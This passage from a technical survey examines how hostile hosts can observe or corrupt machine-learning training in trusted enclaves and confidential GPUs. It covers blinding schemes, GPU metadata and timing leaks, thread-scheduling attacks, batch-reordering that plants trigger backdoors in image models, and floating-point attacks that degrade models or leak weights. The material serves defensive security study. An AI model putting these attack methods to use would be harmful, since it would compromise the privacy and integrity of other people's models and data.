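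The enclave must use each mask only once, because a reused mask, like a reused initialisation vector, would let the host compute the difference between two inputs. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes attacks on later systems that save time by building every mask from a small fixed set of secret vectors. An attacker can work out which combinations the set allows and use them to break the protection.

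Blinding made VGG16 inference 13 times as fast as running it entirely in the enclave, or 10.7 times with a check on the GPU's results, but the host can still see the weights. *Amulet* (2025) also hides the weights by multiplying both inputs and weights by secret matrices, but it too is designed for inference and prepares the masked weights in advance.

Precomputing u = rW doesn't help during training, because the weights change after every batch and the stored value goes out of date. Recomputing it inside the enclave takes the same matrix multiplication that the GPU was supposed to do. Rounding is also harder, because weights can change greatly in size during training. Tramèr and Boneh left private training as an open problem.

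### How DarKnight mixes inputs

DarKnight avoids precomputation by blinding several inputs together. The enclave takes K inputs, typically four to eight, and one vector of random noise. It combines them into K + 1 mixtures using secret coefficients and sends each mixture to a different GPU. Because the layer is linear, the enclave can recover the K true results from the K + 1 returned ones. This adds one computation for every K inputs.

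For an example with two inputs, let x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5 and the noise r = 40. The enclave forms three mixtures:

- x₁ + x₂ + r = 48
- x₁ + 2x₂ + r = 53
- x₁ + x₂ + 2r = 88

If the weight is 2, the GPUs return 96, 106 and 176. Subtracting the first result from the second gives 10, the product for x₂. Subtracting the first from the third gives 80, the product for the noise. Subtracting both from 96 leaves 6, the product for x₁. The real scheme does the same with whole images and weight matrices, and draws new coefficients for each group of inputs.

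In the backward pass, the enclave needs only the sum of each error signal times its input, not the separate products. With error signals of 0.2 and 0.3, the sum is 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.1. The GPUs still hold their mixtures and receive both error signals, along with public coefficients for combining them:

- The first GPU computes (3δ₁ − δ₂) × 48 = 14.4.
- The second computes (δ₂ − δ₁) × 53 = 5.3.
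- The third computes −δ₁ × 88 = −17.6.

These add up to 2.1, and the noise cancels out. The real enclave also multiplies each GPU's result by a secret scale factor before adding the results together. In this example, the scale factor is 1.

### DarKnight's guarantees and its speed

The two versions of DarKnight give different guarantees. The 2020 version uses ordinary floating-point numbers and Gaussian noise with variance σ². Hashemi and colleagues bound the information that the K + 1 mixtures together reveal about one value of an input by

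K²(K + 1)C²α²ₘₐₓ / (α²ₘᵢₙσ²),

where C is the largest possible input value, and αₘₐₓ and αₘᵢₙ are the largest and smallest coefficients, ignoring signs. With K = 4, C = 1 and a ratio of 10 between the squared coefficients, the bound is 800/σ². For the strongest noise they tested, with σ² = 9 × 10⁸, this comes to less than one bit for a one-megapixel image. At that strength, the accuracy of ResNet-152 in inference fell from 72.9% to 70.8%.

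This bound is hard to reconcile with the decoding step, because anyone who has the mixtures 48, 53 and 88 and knows the coefficients can compute both inputs exactly, however strong the noise. The theorem treats the coefficients as fixed numbers, so against a host that sees every mixture, the protection has to come from keeping the coefficients secret.

The published equations suggest that the host could work out the secret scale factors. It can read each GPU's result in the backward pass and the final gradient, which is a weighted sum of those results. Only the few scale factors are unknown, and every weight in the layer supplies an equation. With the scale factors, the host could use the public coefficients to combine the mixtures into the original inputs. In the example, 3 × 48 − 53 − 88 = 3. Hashemi and colleagues do not test this attack.

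The 2021 version uses whole numbers modulo 2²⁵ − 39 and uniformly random noise, so a single mixture reveals nothing about the inputs. But GPUs that pool their mixtures may be able to cancel the noise, as 53 − 48 = 5 does in the example. To protect K inputs from M colluding GPUs, the enclave adds M noise vectors and uses K + M GPUs, plus one more to check the results. Two inputs and one untrustworthy GPU therefore require four GPUs in total.

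Hashemi and colleagues give no guarantee if all the GPUs collude, and suggest renting them in different regions or from different companies. If all the GPUs are attached to one server with a hostile operating system, that system can read every mixture, so the guarantee does not apply.

Even a single GPU receives more than its mixture, because DarKnight also sends it every example's error signals unmasked, on the grounds that they contain no sensitive input data. At the output of an ordinary classifier, the error signal is the predicted probability of each class, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. Only the correct class has a negative entry, which reveals the label. In earlier layers, zeros in the error signal can show which ReLU neurons were active, a pattern that Grover and colleagues used to identify encrypted digits.

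The GPUs also receive the batch's combined gradient so that they can update the model. The host could use this gradient and the error signals to separate the records as described above. A fully connected layer in VGG16 has 4,096 neurons, more than enough to separate a batch of 128. The host would recover the activations entering that layer, or the training records themselves if it were the network's first layer. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can leak information and recommend large batches, but these help less when the host knows the error signals. This attack, too, follows from the equations but has not been tested.

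DarKnight trained VGG16, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 an average of 6.5 times as fast as SGX alone, but 24 to 41 times slower than three unprotected GPUs. Even when the enclave and the GPUs did not work at the same time, the GPU arithmetic took only 4 to 6% of the time. The enclave spent much longer on activation functions and normalisation, and moving data back and forth took another 20 to 26%. Rounding and noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point.

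For comparison, Ge and colleagues report an overhead of only 4.4 to 14.9% on language-model tasks for a system that also combines a TEE with untrusted GPUs. Their system does not hide the records from the GPUs, because it is designed to prove that a company added the promised privacy noise.

### Citadel: separate enclaves for data and model

Citadel keeps all the arithmetic in SGX enclaves and encrypts the messages between them. Its masks protect each data owner from the model owner's secret code, which could otherwise invert the gradients. One training round works like this:

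1. Each data owner's training enclave downloads the encrypted model, decrypts it and computes a gradient on that owner's records. The model's weights and settings arrive separately after attestation, so the code that the data owner inspects does not reveal them.
2. An administrative enclave, whose code everyone can read, has prepared one random mask for each training enclave. The masks add up to zero.
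3. Each training enclave adds its mask to its gradient and sends the result to the aggregator enclave.
4. The aggregator adds up the masked gradients. The masks cancel, and the model owner's code uses the total to update the model.

If three gradients are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 and the masks are 7, −3 and −4, the aggregator receives 7.2, −2.5 and −4.1. These add up to 0.6, as do the original gradients. The administrative enclave makes the masks before training starts and stores them encrypted, so producing them does not slow each round.

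Zhang and colleagues also offer hierarchical aggregation, which needs no masks. The training enclaves add up their gradients in small groups, then add up the group totals in the same way until one enclave holds the full sum and sends it to the aggregator. With 32 enclaves in groups of four, the number of gradients falls from 32 to 8, then 2, then 1. Individual gradients pass only through enclaves whose code the data owners trust.

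With masks, going from 4 to 32 training enclaves lengthened each round by 21 to 94%, depending on the model. Hierarchical aggregation then shortened the 32-enclave rounds by 11 to 36%. Citadel took 1.09 to 1.73 times as long as the same code running without SGX. That baseline used ordinary processors, not GPUs, and the largest model had only 15.9 million parameters, so the result is not directly comparable with DarKnight's much larger slowdown. With 32 training enclaves, Citadel processed data 4.7 to 19.6 times as fast as with a single enclave.

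The model owner still sees the combined gradient. If 32 data owners each contribute a batch of 8, that gradient covers 256 records. At that size, the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 17.5% of ImageNet pictures. Combining gradients hides much less when there are only a few data owners with small batches. Citadel can also continue without slow enclaves by giving the last participant the sum of the unused masks, but the combined gradient then covers fewer data owners.

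If all the data owners but one colluded with the model owner, they could recover the last owner's gradient by computing their own gradients on the current model and subtracting them from the total. Zhang and colleagues argue that collusion requires extra code in the enclaves, which honest owners would notice during inspection. But the colluding parties could do this on their own computers, provided they knew which records their enclaves had used in that round.

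### What the host can still observe

The table lists what remains open to the host under each scheme, apart from the side channels that all four exclude.

| Scheme | Parameters | Layer shapes | Batch timing | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom, inference only | Visible | Visible | Time of each layer | None, since the weights are fixed |
| CalTrain | Later layers visible | Later layers visible | Time of each exchange at the cut | Gradients of the later layers |
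| DarKnight | Visible | Visible | Time of each layer for each group of inputs | Combined gradient of each batch, and each example's error signals |
| Citadel | Encrypted, but total size visible | Only through memory use and timing | Time of each enclave's download and upload | Encrypted, but size visible |

Blinding, like encryption, hides the values in a message but not its length, so a program that trains on text still has to pad its documents. In Citadel, each owner has a separate enclave, so the host can also compare how long each owner's computation takes. An owner whose enclave is consistently slower may be using larger batches.

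Zhang and colleagues note that Citadel could reduce network traffic by sending sparse gradients. The host might then learn from the aggregator's memory accesses which gradient positions each owner sent. OLIVE was designed to prevent this leak.

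## What can the operating system observe when the GPU is protected too?

Some newer GPUs have their own TEE, so they can work on plain training data without the blinding that DarKnight needs. NVIDIA introduced this feature, which it calls confidential computing, in its Hopper data-centre GPUs (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the later Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the feature works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, and NVIDIA recommends the SEV-SNP version.

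The training program runs in that virtual machine, where it reads the files, prepares each batch and starts every GPU operation. A host can still use page traces and, on some AMD servers, ciphertext comparisons to observe this work. Some insiders may need neither method. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software many clouds use to manage programs, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Their system releases decryption keys only to an attested application and disables memory dumps.

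### How data reaches the GPU

Before training starts, the virtual machine has to establish that it is talking to a genuine GPU in the right mode:

1. The GPU boots, and runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU agree on a master key. On an H100 they derive 44 separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. The virtual machine requests a signed attestation report. It checks the GPU's certificates, asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked, and compares the report's measurements of firmware and settings with values that NVIDIA publishes.
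4. If everything matches, the virtual machine allows programs to use the GPU.

The data owner attests the virtual machine, and the virtual machine attests the GPU. Both steps assume that nobody can forge an attestation report, but some hardware attacks make forgery possible.

The GPU sets aside most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from reading it. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts each batch and places it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way. Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so identical batches produce different ciphertexts and the GPU rejects replayed messages.

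Hopper GPUs store data in their protected memory region as plaintext. The memory chips are in the same package as the GPU's processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package. The host has no ciphertext to compare, so CipherSteal's method does not work on activations that stay on the GPU. The host also does not manage the GPU's page tables, so it cannot force page faults to track an embedding lookup on the GPU as it can on the CPU.

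### Links between GPUs

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange activations and gradients over a fast connection called NVLink. NVIDIA's first confidential release for Hopper allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs of a server to one virtual machine and encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the processor, but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Host software cannot read NVLink traffic directly because it does not pass through ordinary memory. Someone who tapped the links or the switches between the GPUs could read the gradients, and an attacker can reconstruct training records from the gradients of some networks.

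Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, but the feature became available only after the chips did. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list the B200 only for single-GPU use. A user later reported working eight-GPU systems in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on such a system, with eight B200s in a TDX virtual machine.

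### What the host can read and change in the staging area

The most detailed outside study of the Hopper design is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), by Gu, Stephen and colleagues. They tested an H100 in confidential mode, attached to a confidential virtual machine, and treated the host as the attacker. Most of NVIDIA's software is closed, so they modified the open-source part of the driver to record what it exchanged with the GPU.

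The driver sends management commands to the GPU through queues in shared memory. It encrypts the contents of each command but not the headers, which show the command's sequence number, how many slots it fills, and which slots each side will read and write next. A host can easily find the queues because the table of their addresses begins with its own address. The host checks the start of every 4 KB page until it finds a number equal to that page's address. Gu and colleagues report that a host can then identify, with high accuracy, the type of a command that fills more than one slot, but they give no figure.

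The host can also alter the unencrypted pointers. It cannot change a command's contents, but it might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers describe this as a partial threat to integrity and do not report using it to change a computation. If the command queues use message counts as the data transfers do, a repeated command should fail its check, and the host could do little more than stop the run.

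Transfer times also leak a little information. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 small transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of a command outweighed the time spent moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. They also set out to test whether the source or destination affected the time, but they report results only for size. The result shows that a timing channel exists, but because these were management transfers rather than batches of training data, it does not show that the channel reveals anything about a model.

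The GPU's registers and memory faults can also leak information. When the researchers read the whole 16 MB range of control registers from outside, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA does not document what most of these mean. One register shows how many memory faults the GPU has reported. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare. However, faults might not be rare in a program that keeps an embedding table too large for the GPU in memory shared with the processor. The GPU would fault whenever it needed a missing page, and the host would see the number and timing of the faults but not the addresses, which the GPU encrypts.

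The study recommends that NVIDIA encrypt the queue headers, make commands take constant time or add random delays, and explain the exposed registers. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. Neither their paper nor the slides for its 2026 conference version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), mention a reply. NVIDIA's white paper, revised in August 2025, still states that "Any request or response that enters or exits the GPU must be encrypted," which is true of the commands' contents but not of their headers.

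### Attacks by other tenants

Two other studies measured leaks between GPUs in the same server. In both, the attacker was another customer or user with no special privileges, not the host.

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) attacked programs that shared NVLink connections on P100 and V100 GPUs, which predate confidential mode. An attacker on one GPU can time its own transfers, which slow down when a victim uses the same link, or read counters that include other programs' traffic. The researchers used these signals to distinguish 18 applications, including deep learning programs, with an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) of up to 97.78%. They also found leakage between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud. The attacker there installed an older driver to access the counters, then identified which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was rendering, with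 a score above 88%.

Neither method carries over directly to a protected training run. NVIDIA disables performance counters in full confidential mode, but a developer mode turns them back on, so an owner should check the settings in the attestation report. On Hopper, a protected eight-GPU job uses every GPU in the server, so no other tenant shares the links. Blackwell also allows smaller groups, so a host could assign the remaining GPUs to its own virtual machine and look for contention on the links. Nobody seems to have tried this, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the switches that newer servers use.

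The second attack needs no link between the GPUs. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), one GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in the server's main memory and timed each read. The reads slowed down when another customer's GPU wrote to main memory through the same memory controller. The delay depended mainly on how many different pages that GPU touched. At 4 GB/s, a transfer that reused a small region had almost no effect, while one spread over many pages added about 80 nanoseconds. The delay stopped growing once the transfer covered about 24 MB of memory.

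The victims were language models answering queries, with part of their data in main memory. The attacker could use the length of the delays to rank the models' answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. The full attack failed on about a third of new victim processes, and it did not work against a common production system that writes to memory in short bursts. Putting the two customers on different memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal.

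Song and colleagues did not test training, and their description of the test machines does not mention confidential mode. That mode might weaken the signal because the GPU can write only to the staging buffers. If the driver reuses a small set of them, the number of pages stays low no matter how much data passes through. A hostile host would have little use for this channel anyway, because it can watch the staging buffers directly.

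### What a host could infer about a training run

None of these studies recorded a protected training run from the host's side. The following is inferred from how the transfers work.

**Batch size.** The host can see how much ciphertext passes through the staging buffers before each step. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver moved a large transfer in pieces of about 517 KB, which the host could count. If the records are images of known size, the host can divide the total by that size to get the batch size. With text, the host learns only the total number of tokens (words or parts of words). For example, 64 texts of 2,048 tokens each take up 1 MB at eight bytes per token, and so do 128 texts half as long. A program could hide both the batch size and the token total by loading the data for many steps at once in blocks of fixed size.

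**Layer sequence.** The layers run inside the GPU, but in most training programs the CPU launches each operation separately. In a synthetic test of a 36-layer language model, Asad and Grunseid counted about 181 launches per step, or five per layer and one for the output. A host that could count launches might work out the number of layers. It would learn less from the time between launches than Park and colleagues learned from instruction times, because the CPU usually submits work well before the GPU runs it.

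It is unclear whether the host can count launches. Asad and Grunseid write that every launch goes through the channel to the GPU's management processor, where Gu and colleagues found the exposed headers. But Gu and colleagues found that launches stay within a closed part of NVIDIA's software that does not use the open driver, and they could only guess how that software protects launches. If Gu and colleagues are right, the host could not detect launches from the headers and would have to look for other changes in shared memory.

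An owner can avoid the question of what separate launches reveal by recording a whole step as a CUDA graph, which the processor starts with a single launch. This also reduces the slowdown from protection. In the synthetic test, a protected step took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one with separate launches, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph.

In a collective operation, every GPU contributes data and receives a combined result, such as the sum of all gradients. Within one server, this traffic travels over NVLink, and a host without access to the counters or the links has no obvious way to see it. Between servers, it passes through the host's network card, where encryption does not hide the size and time of each message. In the common ring method, each of N participants sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient. If each of eight servers sends 24.5 GB per step, the gradient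 is 14 GB, or about 7 billion parameters at two bytes per number.

Checkpoint times are the easiest to detect. A checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model with Adam's optimiser state takes up about 84 GB in 32-bit precision. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, it would occupy one GPU's staging buffers for about eight seconds, compared with a fraction of a millisecond for a 1 MB batch. The host also handles the write to disk that follows. Smaller transfers could reveal the timing of the training steps in between, since many programs regularly copy the loss back to the processor.

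### What protection costs in training

Asad and Grunseid ran the same training jobs with and without protection on one server. Their employer, Confidential.ai, probably has a commercial interest in finding little difference between the two. One of their models was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many parts.

| Model | Unprotected step | Protected step | Extra time |
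|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| Ordinary network, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same network, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

A 30-day run would therefore take between three and seven days longer. The paper's summary gives 10 to 13% and omits the 8-bit result.

Protecting the GPU can add much less overhead when a model answers queries than when it is trained. Asad and Grunseid measured overheads of about 1 to 3% for well-configured language models, but 34 to 39% with standard software that waited for each new token to return from the GPU. On an H200, Schambach and colleagues measured 35 to 63%, with the smallest overhead at the largest batch size. The low figures do not apply to training, because training exchanges far more data between GPUs.

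Protection hardly slows the arithmetic. The extra time comes from launching operations and moving data. Each launch has a fixed overhead, about 12 microseconds on a single GPU, so it matters less as batches grow. Encryption overhead increases with the number of bytes transferred. In the 41-billion-parameter test, the eight GPUs split every layer among them and added up their partial results after each part of the layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Doubling the batch doubles the size of those results along with the amount of arithmetic, so the share of time spent on traffic stays roughly the same.

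Adding GPUs increases that share. With eight GPUs instead of two, each does a quarter of the arithmetic, but under the ring formula each sends 1.75 times the size of the shared result instead of 1 times. Each step is therefore shorter, but communication takes up a larger share of it, and communication is the part that encryption slows.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training overhead to encrypted collectives, but their figures do not fully support this. In a separate test with four GPUs, encryption cut the speed of summing data across GPUs from 185 to 156 GB/s. (The paper gives this as a 10% loss, but it is about 16%.) At the lower speed, the same transfer takes 19% longer, so even a program that did nothing else would slow down by 19%, less than the 24% measured for 8-bit training. The loss may be larger with eight GPUs than with four, or launches and short messages may also contribute.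 Launches took longer on the eight-GPU system, about 31 microseconds each, and short messages between GPUs took about four times as long with encryption.

The unprotected 8-bit step took slightly longer than the 16-bit one, which is another problem for their explanation of the 8-bit result. They suggest that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so that communication takes up more of it. The timings still support the advice to train in 16-bit precision, which was faster both with and without protection.

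The benchmark covers one server, whereas the largest models train on thousands of GPUs in many servers. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data must go through the staging buffers and the processor at both ends. Only about one processor core per GPU can encrypt it at a time. They measured 3.5 to 10 GB/s on this path across their tests, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. If each of a server's eight GPUs handled an eighth of the 14 GB gradient, each would send about 3.5 GB per step in a large ring. That would add 0.35 to 1 second to the step with protection and 0.07 seconds without, unless the program could overlap the transfer with arithmetic.

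A newer standard, TDISP, would let a GPU or network card exchange encrypted data directly with the virtual machine's private memory. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted connection in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid could not yet use the full feature in June. TDISP would remove the staging buffers, which give the host its simplest way to measure batches. The host could still see the sizes of messages between servers.

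## Can the operating system change the trained model without reading it?

A hostile host can interfere with a protected training run as well as watch it. The host decides when each thread runs, delivers the training data, and on some systems sets the processor's arithmetic mode before the enclave starts. Attestation confirms that the right program started, and authenticated encryption reveals any change to a record. But the trained model also depends on the order of the updates and on how the processor rounds each number. A threat model for training therefore has to cover integrity too: the run must produce the same model it would have produced on an uncompromised machine. Without integrity, a hospital could keep every scan private and still receive a model that classifies too many tumours as benign.

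### Pausing a thread and releasing it later

In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, each step starts from the updated parameters of the previous step. With the same data, settings and random seed, the program always produces the same model. To use many processor cores, some programs let several threads update one shared set of parameters at the same time. *HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011) showed that this can work without locks, even though threads sometimes overwrite one another's updates. When each update changed only a few parameters, this was about ten times as fast as methods that used locks. Deep learning systems later adopted the idea.

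A thread in such a program may apply an update based on parameters that other threads have since changed. This does little harm as long as the threads run at similar speeds, but the operating system controls those speeds. *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) showed that an operating system can damage a model just by choosing when threads run.

Their simplest attack exploits the learning rate, the step size η in the update rule. Programs usually lower it in stages, so that early steps are large and late ones make fine adjustments. In the tests it started at 0.1, fell to 0.01 after 150 passes through the data and to 0.001 after 250. The host pauses one thread during the first stage, lets the others continue, and resumes it near the end. That thread still uses a rate of 0.1, so with a gradient of 0.5 it moves a parameter by 0.05, which is 100 times the 0.0005 that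 the other threads would move it.

A step of that size can overshoot. Suppose the loss is 25e², where e is a parameter's distance from its best value. The gradient is 50e, so a step at learning rate η multiplies e by 1 − 50η. At a rate of 0.001 the factor is 0.95, and the parameter moves slightly closer. At 0.1 the factor is −4, which puts the parameter on the other side of its best value and four times as far away.

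Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, an image network that had reached over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A few oversized updates could reduce its accuracy to about 10%, the level of an untrained network, and fewer updates left it between the two. The model recovers if normal training continues, so the host has to attack at the end of training. It lets the other threads finish, resumes the paused one, and terminates it right after its last harmful update.

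### Steering the model towards one label

The host can also push the model towards a label of its choice. A random batch of 64 CIFAR-10 pictures averages about six from each class, but over 200 passes through the data, one or two batches should contain at least 19 pictures from a given class by chance. The host waits until a thread draws such a batch, pauses the thread, and releases it after the learning rate has fallen. The thread's oversized update then favours that class.

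The host must know which pictures have which label, for example because the dataset is public. It can then identify the pictures in a batch from page faults, since each picture takes up about 3 KB, nearly a whole page. The table shows the range of how often the attacked model predicted the chosen class, across tests with three different classes. Without an attack, the model predicts the chosen class about 10% of the time.

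| Paused threads | Batch size | Share of the batch from the chosen class | Predictions of the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 40% | 23–37% |
| 2 | 64 | 30% | 26–37% |
| 4 | 128 | 20% | 11–17% |

The paper's abstract rounds the highest result to about 40%. The attack was weakest with large batches, because strongly unbalanced ones are rarer.

Another version of the attack works even if every thread uses the current learning rate. The host collects many threads that have drawn batches dominated by the same class. It lets them read the same parameters and compute their gradients, then releases the updates one after another. Each update is small, but they point in a similar direction, so together they push the model away from its trained state. This takes many threads, and the tests used up to 1,000.

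### What ran inside an enclave

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues wrote a small program for a real SGX processor. Several threads drew batches from CIFAR-10 and added data to shared memory, but calculated no gradients. A modified page-fault handler counted the pictures from the chosen class, paused the right thread and released it after the others had finished. This confirmed that a host has the control the attack requires, but the researchers never trained and corrupted a complete network inside SGX.

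The accuracy figures come from a PyTorch program running outside SGX, which loaded a trained model and had extra threads make the harmful updates directly. The code published with *Game of Threads* can, according to its description, carry out the two learning-rate attacks with the operating system managing the threads, but it can only simulate the attack that needs many threads. The evidence for each half of the attack is good, but nobody seems to have combined the two halves in one enclave.

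### Defences against a hostile scheduler

The most direct remedy is to make threads wait for one another and combine their gradients into one update per batch. A paused thread then delays the run but cannot apply an old update. TENNOR already works this way, whereas *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021) describes lock-free updates in SLIDE, the program that Qu and colleagues built on. However, waiting slows every thread to the pace of the slowest.

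For programs that keep lock-free updates, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider several partial defences:

- Threads can wait for one another after each pass through the data. This stops the learning-rate attacks but not the one that releases many small updates.
- A central parameter server can hold the learning rate, so that no paused thread has an old copy. Chiron leaves the rate with each training enclave, and the researchers consider it vulnerable to all three attacks.
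- The program can make a thread start its step again if the others have made too many updates in the meantime. With a suitable limit this can block the attack with many threads, but it does not correct an old learning rate.
- Some training methods tolerate a limited number of faulty workers. A hostile operating system can interfere with all of them.

A thread could also reread the learning rate just before each update. But a host that can interrupt an enclave after any instruction could still pause the thread between reading the rate and using it.

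### Choosing the order of the data

Even with a single thread, the order of the batches affects the result. After one pass through N batches with a small learning rate, the parameters are approximately

θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ,

where θ₁ is the starting point, gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at that point, and Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with those that came before it, so it changes with the order.

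In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) damaged models by reordering their training data, without altering any records. The attacker trains its own small model on the same data while the victim model trains. After one full pass through the data, the attacker ranks the examples by how badly its model predicts them, then delivers them in a harmful order, such as easiest first. The table gives the best test accuracy for four such orders.

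| Data | Normal order | Whole batches reordered | Examples regrouped into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| News articles | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

Regrouping does more damage because it can fill a batch with examples that are all easy or all hard. For the picture sets, even the accuracies in the last column come from the first pass, before the attack began. Afterwards the models did little better than guessing. A brief attack can also have a lasting effect. In one test, reordering the batches during the tenth pass left the model about three percentage points less accurate 90 passes later.

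The attacker can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model choose a certain class whenever a picture contains a trigger pattern. The attacker calculates the gradient that pictures with the trigger would produce, samples 300 batches of ordinary pictures, and delivers the batch whose gradient is closest to it. This requires repeating some records and omitting others. With a large flag-like trigger and full knowledge of the model, the attack made a network assign 91% of triggered pictures to the chosen class, compared with 11% normally. An attacker who had only its own small model reached 56% with the same batch size and 68% with a larger one. A trigger of nine white lines, which altered the pictures by the same amount, reached only 34% and 18%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed, so the usual test on held-out data would not expose the backdoor.

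*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the idea by using records from a different dataset to imitate updates. A log of the updates therefore does not always prove which records the program used.

### Does shuffling inside the enclave stop these attacks?

Shumailov and colleagues say the attack could be mounted through the operating system's file handling, but they did not test it against an enclave. The attacker needs to read the records and control their order, and an enclave can prevent both. If the records are encrypted, the host cannot train its own model on them or rank them. If the enclave also picks the order with private random numbers, the host cannot choose which record comes next. Each record's authentication tag must cover its position in the file, or the host could return record 7 when the program requests record 3.

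Shuffling inside the enclave should therefore stop the published attacks, provided that the program avoids some mistakes:

- It should generate its random numbers inside the enclave, for instance with the processor's own generator. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must be able to show where the randomness for choosing batches came from.
- It should stop when it cannot read a record. If it skips unreadable records, the host can remove any record by reporting a disk error.
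- It should not draw a new order after a restart, because the host could restart it until a favourable order came up.

One way to fix the order is to derive it from the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes a method in which changing one bit of the dataset gives a completely different order. The method is meant to stop a dishonest trainer from designing records to suit a known order. In an enclave it would also give the same order after every restart, but anyone with a copy of the dataset could predict each batch. Mixing in a secret key kept in the enclave's sealed storage would prevent such predictions.

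Private shuffling does not stop the attacks in *Game of Threads*, because the host only chooses when each batch's update takes effect. The enclave still draws the batches at random.

### Arithmetic settings left by the host

Processors have control registers that determine how they round numbers and handle results that are too large or too small. SGX does not reset these registers when a program calls into an enclave, so the enclave's own software has to do it. *Faulty Point Unit* (Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2022) found that five of seven SGX runtimes (the software layers that prepare an enclave to run a program) did not do this properly. An attacker without administrator rights could change the settings with one instruction just before the call.

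The effect depends on which part of the processor does the arithmetic. Compilers for 64-bit programs normally use the SSE instructions, which let the attacker change the rounding but not the precision. The older x87 unit also lets the attacker reduce the precision from 64 significant bits to 24. In a test enclave that multiplied 2.1 by 3.4 on the x87 unit, this raised the error from about 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁷. The attacker could also leave the unit in a state where the multiplication returned NaN ("not a number").

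Alder and colleagues then ran a trained network in an enclave and gave it 100 handwritten digits. The normal SSE version classified all of them correctly under every rounding mode. A version compiled for the x87 unit got only 4 to 8% right at the lowest precision, and with two of the rounding modes it classified every digit as a 2. The JavaScript interpreter running the network may have malfunctioned, since it uses floating-point numbers for many other jobs. Low precision alone probably does not explain the errors, because neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, which have the same 24 significant bits.

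These were tests of inference, and the researchers had trained the network outside the enclave. In training, a forced rounding mode could push every update in the same direction, but the drift would probably be small. Near 0.2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If always rounding down lowers a weight by half that gap per step, the weight would drift by less than 0.0002 over 23,400 steps. Rounding errors within the matrix sums could add to this. An invalid result would do far more damage because it can spread through the whole model, but the owner would soon notice.

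The same flaw can reveal weights, even in programs that use SSE. The attacker sets the processor to raise an exception when a result falls below the smallest normal 64-bit number, about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The enclave then multiplies the attacker's input x by a secret weight w. If the exceptions begin when x drops below 4.4 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the magnitude of w is about 0.5. A binary search with 1,040 calls recovered single secret numbers between 0 and 1 with an average error of less than a millionth.

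In a neural network, the method finds only the largest and smallest weight attached to each input. It found all four input weights of a toy network that computes logical AND, but only 8 of the 16 in a small flower classifier. It does not recover signs or biases, and it may fail if the program rescales its inputs. Like other attacks that search for weights, it requires fixed weights and inputs chosen by the attacker, so it suits inference much better than training.

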